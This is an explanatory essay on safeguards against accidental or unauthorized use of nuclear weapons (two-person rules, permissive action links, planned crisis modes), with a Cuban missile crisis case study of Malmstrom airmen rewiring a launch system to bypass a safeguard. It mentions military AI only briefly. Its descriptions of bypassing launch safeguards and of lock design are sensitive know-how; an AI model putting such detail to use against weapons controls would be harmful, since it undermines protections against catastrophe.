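# Safeguards that hold in a crisis: rules, locks and planned crisis modes, from nuclear weapons to military AI

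## The three designs and what they are meant to prevent

A safeguard on a weapon is any rule, device or arrangement meant to stop the weapon from acting by accident or without authority. Nuclear-armed states have the longest experience with them. Since the 1950s they have made crews work in pairs, put coded locks on bombs, and decided in advance who may act if the national leadership is dead or out of reach. Armed forces that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem with software, where the safeguard may be a contract term, a filter or a withheld permission. In both fields, a mistaken or unauthorized act would do the most harm in a crisis, which is also when the people holding the weapon have the strongest reasons to want the safeguard gone. A relaxation is any weakening of a safeguard during a crisis.

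Suppose an artillery battery near a hostile border holds nuclear shells that only the head of government can release. Enemy armour is a few hours away, the link to headquarters keeps dropping, and a request for permission has to pass up through several commands before an answer can come back down. The battery commander can wait and risk losing the shells unfired, or try to fire without permission. Whether he can fire depends on what his government decided years before. If it relied on a standing order, he can break the order. If it locked the shells and kept the code, he can only wait. Or it may have told him in advance that he may fire on his own judgment once certain conditions hold and nobody above him answers.

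Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes American officials' fear in Kennedy's time that a commander under pressure would persuade himself that Washington would agree if it only knew how bad things were. The delay a government can accept depends on the crisis. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders may have only minutes if they mean to launch on warning of an attack, but days or weeks in other crises.

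### Always and never

A US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, gives each half its usual name. Positive control covers the measures that make sure crews carry out an authorized order. Negative control covers the measures that prevent accidental or unauthorized use. (Officials also use "positive control" more loosely, for firm custody of a weapon, so the phrase needs some care.)

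The demand applies to people as much as to hardware. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the human chain of command has to get a properly authorized launch order to the crews and prevent a launch without one. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, turn the demand into a security policy for computer systems, which must always let authorized staff detect a threat and launch a response, and never let unauthorized staff launch.

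The two halves conflict because every condition that blocks a wrongful use is one more thing that has to go right for a rightful one. Suppose any given officer is alive and at his post nine times in ten, independently of the others. If a launch needs one particular officer, a genuine order gets through 90 per cent of the time. If it needs two particular officers, the figure falls to 81 per cent. Adding a third officer and letting any two of the three launch raises it to about 97 per cent, but also raises the number of pairs who could conspire from one to three. Anderson writes that the typical military arrangement requires two out of some larger number of keyholders, with enough of them that at least two survive combat losses.

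Hardware safeguards involve the same trade-off. US warheads contain a "weaklink", a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that engineers design to fail early in a fire or a crash. It fails before the barrier around the firing circuit does, so the weapon is already disabled by the time stray current could reach that circuit. Features like this help designers meet a Department of Defense requirement that, before the weapon receives its enabling signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a million per credible accident, or one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. They also mean that a weapon caught in a fire during an enemy attack may be unusable when the President calls for it.

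The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the warheads, has a term for each kind of failure. Its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) defines "deliberate unauthorized use" as theft or an unauthorized detonation that results from a malevolent act. It defines "denial of authorized use" as any unauthorized act that would prevent a weapon from being available or working as intended. A lock that works as designed but delays a crew by twenty minutes fits neither definition. A separate clause covers that kind of drawback by requiring staff to evaluate each control for harm to the other aims and document the trade-off.

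### Three ways to build a safeguard

A procedural rule works only if people follow it. Under the two-person rule, for example, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized step. If the two agree to break the rule, nothing physical stops them.

A hardware-enforced lock is a physical or electronic barrier that the people holding the weapon cannot open without something held elsewhere. The standard example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. British missile submarines carry their arming material in safes, but these count as a procedural rule rather than a hardware-enforced lock because, by Anderson's account, the boat's own officers control them. The officers also have a letter from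 the Prime Minister on when to use the missiles, and they can fire if they agree.

A planned crisis mode is a looser setting that the authorities approve in advance, with a stated trigger and, ideally, limits on its scope and duration. From the late 1970s American planners feared that a Soviet strike on the national leadership would leave nobody able to unlock an intact arsenal. Their answer was a backup control system for times of tension, which lets certain combinations of office holders or field commanders arm weapons jointly. Predelegation is also a planned crisis mode. It gives commanders authority beforehand to act under stated conditions if they cannot reach their superiors.

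Working systems mix the designs. To launch an American land-based missile, two officers must each turn a key, and they also need a launch code from outside. U.S. Air Force doctrine classes both the two-person concept and permissive action links (PALs), which are code locks on weapons, as "positive measures". That makes sense for a commander who has to run both, but they work differently in a crisis, because two frightened officers can quickly abandon a procedure but still won't have a code that was withheld from them.

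### How a safeguard comes loose

The most orderly way to relax a safeguard is a waiver, in which someone with authority orders the unit to set the safeguard aside. American rules leave room for this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars staff from deviating from established procedures "except in an emergency". Its definition of an emergency includes hostile acts and combat that leave people or equipment unavailable, as well as extraordinary measures to protect, move or even employ nuclear weapons. The same instruction keeps the President as the sole authority for use, so the exception does not authorize staff to fire the weapons. But it allows them to depart from procedure in the conditions that strain the procedure most, and the definition does not specify who decides that an emergency exists.

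Crews can also bypass a safeguard without asking anyone, even when there is no crisis. In 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded a plane with six cruise missiles that carried live warheads, and the plane flew them to Louisiana. Five checks should have caught the error, but they were not independent. If they had been, and each missed one error in ten, all five would have missed the same error only once in 100,000 times. According to Anderson, the handlers had an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not wait for the inspection or look through the glass portholes at the warheads, nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing with the live missiles. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist.

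A less noticeable way to bypass a lock is to hand out the code early. In the 1950s, pilots of single-seat aircraft armed their bombs by typing a six-digit code into a keypad after takeoff, and headquarters could withhold the code until the plane was in the air. If headquarters instead issued its codes at the start of an alert, fearing that communications would fail later, the lock would still be on the weapon and would pass inspection, but the crew could open it at any time.

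Finally, an approved crisis mode can replace the normal one. This differs from a waiver because people choose the terms before the crisis, when there is time to argue about them. The U.S. Air Force's safety rules (2024) contain a small example. On some systems, crews may jettison a nuclear weapon in an emergency, but they must follow plans and procedures already prescribed for the area.

The United States grades the readiness of its forces on a scale of defense conditions, or DEFCON, which runs from 5 in ordinary peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way. Moving to a lower number puts forces on shorter notice and can trigger a planned crisis mode, but it does not authorize anyone to use a nuclear weapon.

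### Whom the safeguard has to stop

A thief is in some ways the easiest person to stop, because he has neither the code nor any right to be near the weapon. Guards, alarms and locks all work against him. According to an earlier summary that Anderson quotes, the aim for American weapons is that even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code.

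The two-person rule and personnel screening exist largely to guard against threats from crew members, who already have access and know the routine. According to Lin, the US Department of Defense continuously evaluates people with nuclear duties and can disqualify them for reasons including money trouble, drug misuse and security violations.

Allies pose a different problem. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described it to Kennedy after American officials visited airfields in Germany and Turkey. Aircraft stood ready to take off with fully operational nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist in the party, told him to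 shoot the bomb. The pilot might have acted on a whim or on an order from his own national command, and screening pilots for personal reliability would not prevent a takeoff under such an order.

Safeguards may also have to restrain the chain of command itself. Dual control applies, in Anderson's words, "at all levels below the President". A launch that the President orders is authorized, so American safeguards are not meant to stop it. But between the President and the crew are the commands that store codes and write procedures, and any of them may come to care more about readiness than about the lock. A PAL cannot stop a headquarters that holds the code, even if it would defeat a well-equipped thief. Governments do not always say whom their safeguards are meant to stop. The Kennedy administration presented its policy of technical controls to Congress as protection against foreigners, although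 the first concern on Wiesner's list was a rogue officer. With military AI, suppliers and armed forces already dispute who may lift a restriction.

### Five questions for comparing designs

1. *Who can relax it?* For a procedural rule the answer is often the people in the room. For a lock it is whoever holds the code, and for a planned crisis mode it is whoever can declare that the trigger has occurred.

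2. *How fast?* A crew can drop a procedure at once, whereas a code has to travel. Speed helps a genuine order, and it helps a mistaken one just as much, because it removes the time in which somebody might have caught the error.

3. *Who would notice?* The six warheads from Minot were missing for 36 hours before anyone knew, and for nine of those hours the plane sat unguarded on a runway. An informal shortcut produces no message to headquarters. A request for a code does.

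4. *Does it return to normal afterwards?* A crew that has learned a code still knows it after the crisis has passed. Designers therefore need a way to change the codes on weapons that a government has authorized and then stood down, and later American devices allow this in the field. An informal checklist has no expiry date, and a planned mode has one only if somebody wrote it in.

5. *What happens if communications fail?* American submarine crews need an authorization code from outside the boat before they can launch a missile. The British government worried that under such a system a commander could find himself unable to arm his weapons after an attack had killed the President and every lawful successor, and it left the decision with the officers on board. The American arrangement risks a failure to retaliate, while the British one depends on the restraint of a few officers who have lost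 contact with home.

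## The case for rules carried out by trained people

The best reason to rely on rules carried out by trained people is that people can recognise a situation no designer foresaw. A lock on a British missile submarine would stay shut whether the government had been destroyed or the radio had failed, but the officers on board can at least try to find out which has happened.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) require two qualified people in the cockpit whenever a ground crew tows an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. If a fuel fire breaks out beside the aircraft and only one qualified person is nearby, that person can tow it clear alone and explain the decision afterwards, because the Air Force permits departures from the rules in an emergency. If engineers had built the same requirement into the aircraft's brakes, that person could not move the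 aircraft away from the fire until a second qualified person arrived.

A rule also adds no part to the weapon that could fail. If coded switches worked 99 times in 100, a force of 1,000 missiles would have about ten that crews could not fire when the President ordered it. An enemy who learned how to damage the switches might disable many more.

A commander who controls his own missiles is also responsible both if they fail to fire and if they fire by mistake, so he has reason to care about both. Once a distant headquarters holds the code, he is responsible for weapons he cannot use, and the staff officer with the code may never have seen the unit that needs it to fire.

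The US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all opposed locks when Congress's joint committee on atomic energy took an interest in them, around the time Kennedy became President. So did General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command in charge of bombers and long-range missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," and they thought readiness mattered more. They considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them," a standard that treated readiness as fixed and asked only for as much safety as it allowed.

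All of this assumes that the people are good at the job, and the Air Force does spend months preparing them. According to *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016), officers bound for the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos, trained for two to three months at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where they practised launch procedures in a simulator of the control centre. They then spent another month or two at their own base before they went on duty. However, crews in a simulator can only rehearse situations that their instructors thought of, so training makes them reliable at the procedure without showing how they will judge something new.

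### The two-person rule, step by step

The two-person rule is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out a wrong or unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon or a critical component, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). The Air Force has since replaced that instruction, but its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) apply the same idea to missile crews.

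Each member of the pair must be able to catch the other's mistakes, so a technician and a clerk who happens to be nearby do not qualify. The pair must stay together for the whole job, although the 2013 instruction allowed one of them to go briefly out of sight where constant observation was unsafe or physically impossible.

Because people cannot watch a launch panel constantly, two-person teams also put seals on it and on other critical equipment. They inspect the seals at each change of crew, or every 24 hours if the crew has not changed. If all the seals on a component are broken or doubtful, two people must keep it under continuous control until they have restored the seals, and the unit must investigate. The Air Force also divides up the codes, so no individual or courier team may hold a combination of codes that would reveal everything needed to enable or launch a weapon.

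Two certified officers are on duty in the control centre at all times. One may sleep, but both must be awake if the blast door is unsecured, if a visitor is present (with narrow exceptions for senior officers of the unit), or if someone has unlocked the container of authenticators, the secret codes used to check whether an order is genuine. When a launch order arrives, both officers must authenticate it before either sends a command or moves the enable or launch switches.

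The two-person rule protects best against a single person who is careless, ill or disloyal. If one officer in a thousand would break the procedure on an ordinary day, and their reasons are unrelated, both members of a random pair would break it only about once in a million. That calculation doesn't hold in a crisis, because a crisis gives both officers the same reason at the same time.

### War orders and emergencies

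American rules treat a war order differently from an emergency. One of the Department of Defense's four surety standards, the basic requirements for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control, calls for measures to prevent deliberate arming or launch "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority." A valid order to fire therefore lifts the ban on firing. The other safety rules stay in force, and the U.S. Air Force tells its missile crews that "Safety rules always apply, even during war."

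In an emergency, though, a commander may set a specific rule aside without asking anyone first. He must report the deviation "as soon as practical," and he still may not fire a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. American forces must also keep custody of their weapons until a valid order allows their transfer to an ally. The U.S. Air Force gives its bomber units the same permission with the same limits.

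Within those limits, a commander could still make an unauthorized launch easier, for example by leaving a seal broken or letting one person do a job meant for two.

The 2013 instruction defined emergencies more narrowly than the Department did. It allowed U.S. Air Force units to depart from the two-person rule if an emergency immediately threatened the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon or critical component, and it stated that "War plan exercises are not considered emergencies." A general who wants more missiles ready by the weekend does not have an emergency under the instruction, but he has a better argument under the Department's definition, which extends to combat conditions.

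The U.S. Air Force normally requires at least two control centres to be able to monitor each missile in a squadron and block its launch. If only one can, the crews must switch to a special single-centre procedure or make the missiles safe. The Air Force exempts "ECC operations", short for emergency combat capability, from the two-centre requirement. It also used that term in October 1962 for missiles that were not yet fully in service.

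### Malmstrom, October 1962

The surety standards already existed by then. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, a senior official dates them to 1960 and says they had not changed in substance before the recent revision. The Air Force had also looked at the danger of inadvertent launch. *Appendix 6.1 Fletcher Committee Report Redacted* (2016) lists an August 1961 study on giving the Minuteman more protection against it.

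Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was the first Minuteman base. Hallsell (2021), the missile wing's historian, describes its construction in *Building Malmstrom’s Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*. Each flight of ten missiles had an underground control centre with a crew of two. Engineers designed the system to require commands from two different centres for a launch, so four officers would have to act together.

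When the Cuban missile crisis began, the wing had the ten missiles of Alpha flight and only one control centre, so by design it could not launch anything. (Hallsell writes that the other centres had not been built, but according to *Wing I and 564 SMS Malmstrom AFB, MT, Chronology 1959-2014*, contractors had finished construction on the last of the Minuteman facilities by 27 September. The other centres had probably been built but did not yet have working equipment.)

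After President Kennedy's televised address on 22 October, General Power told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find out whether he could ready all ten missiles and to work out how to launch them. Andrus's airmen wired the critical part of a second launch control unit into the circuits of Alpha's control centre, so that two crews in the same room could turn four keys at once. Hallsell writes that the aim was to "bypass the weapon system's safety procedures" and that Andrus had to "kluge the system".

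The airmen kept the same number of keys but put them all in one room. In the original design, a crew that panicked or turned disloyal would have needed help from a second crew that it could not see or threaten. In Alpha's control centre, all four officers heard the same news and rumours, and anyone who took over the room would have had every key.

SAC also worried about accidents. The wing had accepted the missiles before contractors finished testing them, and its maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. SAC asked the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division to evaluate at once whether the flight might launch by accident. The missiles passed, but SAC still had the heavy steel silo lids closed, disconnected and locked by hand, so a missile that ignited by mistake would have exploded inside its silo. If a genuine order came, maintenance crews would have to reconnect the explosive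 charges that blew the lid open, then drive away in a waiting pickup truck before the launch.

This did not fully reassure Andrus. He later recalled that being 99 per cent sure of avoiding an inadvertent launch was "not good enough" when the result could be a third world war.

The first missile went on alert at 3:07 in the afternoon on 27 October. Hallsell (2022), in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, identifies it as the one in silo A-06, near the town of Neihart. The whole flight was on alert five days later, which would be 1 November. The chronology lists the entire flight under 27 October, but also notes that its condition was closer to emergency combat status than to true alert. SAC did not declare the flight operational until 11 December. Hallsell dates Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw the Soviet missiles to 29 October in the earlier article and to 28 October, the correct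 date, in the later one. The wing was therefore still bringing missiles to alert after Khrushchev had backed down.

### Sagan's version and the base's

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, told a more alarming story at a conference shortly before he published *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his book on accidents and near-accidents with nuclear weapons. Connor reported in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* that Sagan had found evidence that officers at Malmstrom "jerry-rigged" their missiles so they could launch them immediately and independently. He also said that someone altered the evidence during an investigation after the crisis to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done.

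The two accounts agree that airmen at Malmstrom changed the launch system during the crisis in a way that removed a safeguard. They differ over who was responsible. In Sagan's account, officers gave themselves the ability to launch and hid it from their superiors, whereas in Hallsell's, the head of SAC, General Power, told Andrus to find a way. Both could be true if Power gave the order and nobody told Washington how Andrus had carried it out. Hallsell does not mention an investigation or altered evidence.

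The evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others. Hallsell cites SAC's own history of the crisis, declassified in 1992, for the check on accidental launch. He relies on an undated memoir by Andrus and on the historian Michael Dobbs for the rewiring. Andrus had no obvious reason to invent a story about defeating his own safeguards, but he was writing about his own success. The account of the cover-up relies on what Sagan reported finding.

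The claim that the crews could have launched without authority is inferred from the wiring, and it needs a qualification that Connor's report leaves out. As long as the lids stayed locked and their charges disconnected, four officers with four keys could at most have blown up a missile in its silo. To launch one, they would have needed a maintenance crew at the silo to reconnect the charges, so "immediately" seems too strong. But if the control centre had told a maintenance crew that the order had come, the crew would have had little reason to doubt it.

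### How a rule wears away

Power had the most to gain from relaxing the safeguard, and he could also order it. His command would get ten more missiles on alert during the worst crisis of the Cold War. He had no similar stake in keeping the second control centre, which was there to help prevent an unauthorised launch. SAC did call in another organisation to check for accidents, but Hallsell doesn't mention anyone responsible for checking whether putting all four officers in one room was as safe as splitting them between two.

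In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, the sociologist Glaeser (2025) offers an explanation of why units in general drift this way. In peacetime, a unit follows barracks routine, and its members want the approval of the official chain of command. As war approaches, survival matters more to them than promotion, and their attention moves "from following regulations to getting the job done as it is locally understood." They also talk much more to the officers beside them than to distant headquarters, so the nearby officers' opinions matter more to them. A unit can drift without anyone deciding to disobey, because its members still think they are carrying out their orders but interpret those orders in light of what is happening around them.

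Glaeser's clearest example comes from the Soviet side. On 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The commander of Soviet forces on the island had ordered his subordinates not to act without his explicit confirmation, but he had fallen ill and they could not reach him. His deputies went ahead, believing they were acting in good faith. Their training had taught them that bombers usually follow reconnaissance aircraft, and they had just spent a sleepless night expecting an invasion. In Washington, many of Kennedy's advisers took the attack for a deliberate escalation by Moscow.

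Glaeser bases this argument on a theory of institutions and the history of one crisis. He does not compare units that kept their rules with units that dropped them, so his study helps explain how rules erode more than how often they do. Malmstrom also fits his argument only partly, because the regulations gave way to an order from the top of SAC, which Andrus was following, rather than to a purely local idea of the job. Glaeser does allow for this, since he argues that a crisis changes generals and civilian leaders too, and at Malmstrom the change in priorities seems to have started with the general.

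Others may find it hard to tell when people have set a rule aside. A broken lock is physical evidence, but a crew that skips a check leaves the equipment looking the same as before. Airmen could even undo the rewiring at Malmstrom. A commander today has to report an emergency deviation, and in December 2024 the Air Force revised its missile rules to clarify how units report violations. But the report still depends on the same commander who judged that there was an emergency and deviated from the rule.

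Secrecy weakens outside checks. In a review of the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) argues that a small and largely unaccountable group inside the government "created an illusion of safety", and that even presidents and defense secretaries often did not know how large the dangers were.

When a shortcut succeeds, it then looks harmless. No one launched a missile by mistake, so the episode entered the wing's history as an achievement. Andrus wrote that his years in SAC had convinced him that professional airmen could outsmart any weapon system. Hallsell repeats the remark as a tribute to the wing in the base's sixtieth-anniversary article. He adds that the Minuteman's success in the crisis, along with improvements to the next model, led Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to authorize a force of 1,000 missiles.

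A clean record is weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. Suppose a shortcut carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster each time it is used, the level of doubt Andrus found unacceptable. Commanders who used it in ten crises would still have about a 90 percent chance of getting through all of them safely. After ten safe uses, an officer would remember how useful the shortcut had been, but could hardly tell it from one that carried no risk.

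### When judgement prevented a launch

Defenders of rules can point out that people also stopped disasters in the same crisis by refusing to go along with what was happening. On the evening of 27 October, American ships were dropping practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine had been under water for days. Its batteries were almost flat, and men were fainting in the heat. The Americans meant the charges as a signal, but the Soviet crew took them for an attack. According to the men aboard, an American plane opened fire with machine guns after the boat surfaced. The exhausted captain ordered a dive and told his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine group's chief of staff, was on board and talked him out of it.

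The accounts differ on how he did so. Glaeser says he used persuasion. In Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), three officers vote on whether to fire and Arkhipov votes no. In Wright's *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), he overrules the captain after a second officer has agreed to fire and supplied his half of the key. If Wright's version is correct, the two-person rule had failed, because both men whose consent the procedure required had given it before Arkhipov stopped them.

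The next case is less certain. In the early hours of 28 October, missile crews on the Japanese island of Okinawa are said to have received a properly coded order to launch 32 nuclear cruise missiles. Captain William Bassett, the senior field commander on duty, would have expected a move to DEFCON 1, the highest state of readiness, before a launch, and he noticed that nobody had told him of one. He held the missiles back and asked for confirmation. Someone had issued the order by mistake. Wright cautions that the details still need to be verified, and Glaeser notes that no one has found documents to support the oral accounts.

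If it happened as told, Bassett's caution shows what a trained person can add. A lock would not have helped, because the order came with the right codes, but Bassett saw that the order did not fit with everything else he knew about the crisis. Glaeser concludes from both episodes that local decisions can calm a crisis as well as inflame it, provided the people making them keep the wider strategy in mind.

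People on the spot can also fail to use their judgement. Early in the crisis, crews at Vandenberg put nuclear warheads on nine of ten missiles that SAC had set aside for tests. They launched the tenth on 26 October, following its normal test schedule. According to Wright, Kennedy did not know about the test. No one seems to have broken a rule, but Sagan pointed out that none of those responsible had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base that was arming its missiles.

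People can use discretion to keep a safeguard or to bypass it, and the pressure on them varies. To keep the safeguard, Andrus would have had to disappoint a superior who was pressing him to get missiles ready. Arkhipov had enough seniority to argue with the captain, but he was aboard only one of the four Soviet submarines that sailed for Cuba with nuclear torpedoes that October. Bassett, if the story is true, had a concrete inconsistency to point to. A crew without someone of Arkhipov's standing, or without outside information to check an order against, is much less able to resist.

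## The case for locks that the crew cannot open

People who favour locks do not want the outcome to depend on whether someone like Arkhipov is aboard. A crew without the code cannot arm the weapon, even if they are exhausted, frightened or sure that war has begun. The drawback is that the person who decides may know less than the crew about what is happening at the weapon.

### Token custody

The American case for locks began with weapons in allied hands. Late in 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) bases in Europe. Two years later, in the committee's *Executive Session* (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that American possession of the weapons at those bases had been "just a token custody". He worried about unstable allied governments and about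 a "Colonel's Revolt", in which rebel officers would seize the bombs. Harold Agnew, the physicist who told the German airfield's sentry to shoot the bomb, had suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands.

The White House was already looking at the problem in April 1961, when, according to the *NSAM List*, an index of presidential security memoranda, Kennedy's staff issued one on protecting NATO's nuclear weapons from unauthorized use. Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually shortened to NSAM-160. (Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* presents the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis came four months later.)

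Wiesner had sent Kennedy a memorandum on the options a week before the order. He listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Keep American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority during high tension or actual combat.
4. Make the weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them by force.

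He thought existing measures already did the first, at least in part. For the third, he wrote that the available equipment would "certainly deter" unauthorized use, a weaker claim than saying it would prevent such use. The fourth would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet.

The bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On bombs that were hard to modify, a mechanical combination lock would instead cover the socket for the arming plug, which crews had to insert before the bomb could work. Units would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a very small missile and the weapon troops were most likely to carry close to the enemy, would have no lock because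 Wiesner had no hardware to offer for it.

Kennedy chose the widest of five options for fitting the locks. It covered American as well as allied forces, weapons based in Britain, and naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. He could have started with the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that stood ready for quick take-off. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million, or about $3,300 per weapon if Anderson is right that about 7,000 weapons were involved. The work would take until August 1964, and even the narrowest option would have taken until June 1963.

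Holifield's committee had wanted locks against saboteurs, spies and rebellious allies, but saw no need for them on weapons that Americans held on their own ships. Lemnitzer agreed, and told the committee that if an enemy destroyed a headquarters, American troops would be left with weapons that did not work. He had some reason to worry about communications, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

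Wiesner had already answered this objection. He argued that a unit that can receive an order to fire can also receive a code, and that nobody controls a unit that cannot receive orders anyway. This is a good answer for a force that will fire only on orders, but it does not help a commander whose government wants him to act alone if headquarters is gone. Wiesner also pointed out that Washington could always release the code to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapon as ready to use as an unlocked one, and as weakly controlled.

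The government quickly came to treat the locks as urgent. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO programme the highest national priority. In August the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for long-range missiles in the United States until officials had considered a feasibility report.

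The generals eventually accepted the locks because they could move a locked weapon closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture it and use it, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004). But a safeguard may not make an army safer if it lets the army take more risks. If a lock halved the chance that captors could use a bomb, but the army responded by putting twice as many bombs within their reach, the danger would be the same as before.

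### Moving the decision away from the pressure

Without locks, the commander of any unit that holds a weapon might talk himself into firing it. Suppose 500 units hold weapons, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing without authority during a crisis. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that at least one fires is about 5 per cent. If the weapons are locked and five headquarters hold the codes, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly releasing them, the chance of a wrongful release is about 0.05 per cent, and a unit would still have to use the code.

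The numbers are invented, and people in the same crisis do not act independently. But the comparison shows why advocates of locks care about how many people can make the mistake. It is easier to choose, train and supervise the staff of a few headquarters than several hundred crews.

A lock also protects the custodian, because an officer who doesn't know the combination can't be forced to reveal it. The sentry with the carbine would no longer have to decide in a few seconds whether to shoot an allied pilot, because a pilot who took off, even on orders from his own government, would still have no usable bomb.

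None of this guards against a mistake at the headquarters that holds the code, like the one in the Okinawa story.

### How a permissive action link works

In the early PAL design that Agnew helped to promote, a decoder deep inside the weapon interrupted the arming circuits until it received the right signal. Bellovin, a computer security researcher, draws from this the general rule that a lock should block the one path that every use of the device has to take, since a lock on any other path would leave a way around it.

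Soldiers have to enter the code under fire, so it cannot be very long. Anderson reports that the American weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable in battlefield conditions. Short codes are easy to guess if nothing limits the number of guesses. A thief who tried a new four-digit code every five seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 14 hours. If the weapon disabled itself after five wrong codes, his chance of guessing the right one would be one in 2,000 with four digits and one in 200 billion with twelve.

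A thief with tools would try to bypass the lock rather than guess the code. Bypassing the early PALs was difficult but possible, and designers put false markings on some of them to mislead anyone without the manual. In later weapons, they placed the lock deep among the parts that make the weapon work, inside a skin that detects tampering. One weapons designer, quoted by Bellovin, compared bypassing such a lock to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The thief would have to take the weapon apart and rebuild it, which is work for the factory that made it.

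He would also have to do it without setting off the weapon's defences. Depending on the type, these deform the nuclear core, destroy parts that the explosion needs, or scatter the plutonium without a nuclear blast. Anderson writes that American planners assume a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. The defences therefore have to work almost every time. If they worked nine times in ten, thieves with ten bombs would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one usable weapon.

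Maintenance creates another risk, because a technician who exposes the lock to replace its power supply might learn the code. Designers therefore gave each small batch of weapons its own code instead of using one code for all of them. By the late 1960s American strategy also called for releasing only some weapons, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany, so the President's order had to produce the codes for those batches. Headquarters must be able to calculate a single bomb's code from a master code, but the technician who services that bomb must not be able to calculate the master code from the bomb's code.

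The first combination locks had three or four digits, and some later ones let two people hold half the number each. Electromechanical types followed:

- Category A, for missiles, took a four-digit code from a portable box that the crew plugged into the weapon.
- Category B, for bombs, needed fewer wires, so a pilot could unlock the bomb from the cockpit. Crews could also lock it again or change the code.
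- Category C took six digits and disabled the bomb after too many wrong ones.
- Category D answered to several six-digit codes, so one message could unlock one group of weapons. Other codes were for training or for disabling the weapon.
- Category F took twelve digits and was at least partly electronic.

Bellovin found no sign that anyone can bypass a Category F PAL. But in 1981, almost twenty years after NSAM-160, half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks, so the strength of the best lock was a poor measure of how well most weapons were protected.

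### Strong links, weak links and the unique signal

A PAL is meant to stop people from using a weapon without authorization. Lightning, a fuel fire or a crash can send current to the wrong place in the weapon, so designers needed other devices to guard against those hazards.

In the early Cold War, the simplest protection was to store the bomb without its nuclear core. Custodians kept the core in a vault, and staff inserted it in the bomb when they needed the weapon. Inserting the core became too slow once an attack might arrive by missile. Crawford, in *nuclear safety*, describes the switch to sealed weapons, which began in 1957 with a small warhead for an air-to-air missile. Crews could store a sealed weapon ready for use, but its core was no longer protected by a vault. Engineers replaced the vault with an electrically isolated region inside the weapon, around the parts that fire it.

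Current can enter that region only through a strong link, a switch built to stay off in any accident the designers can foresee. It lets current through only after it receives a unique signal. Bellovin describes the signal as a pattern of 24 bits, chosen because no likely accident would produce it, and a single wrong bit locks the switch. There are about 16.8 million possible patterns. The right one is not secret, because it only has to guard against accidents. Crawford treats the PAL's secret code as a kind of unique signal, but it is better to keep the two apart because the code is there to stop people.

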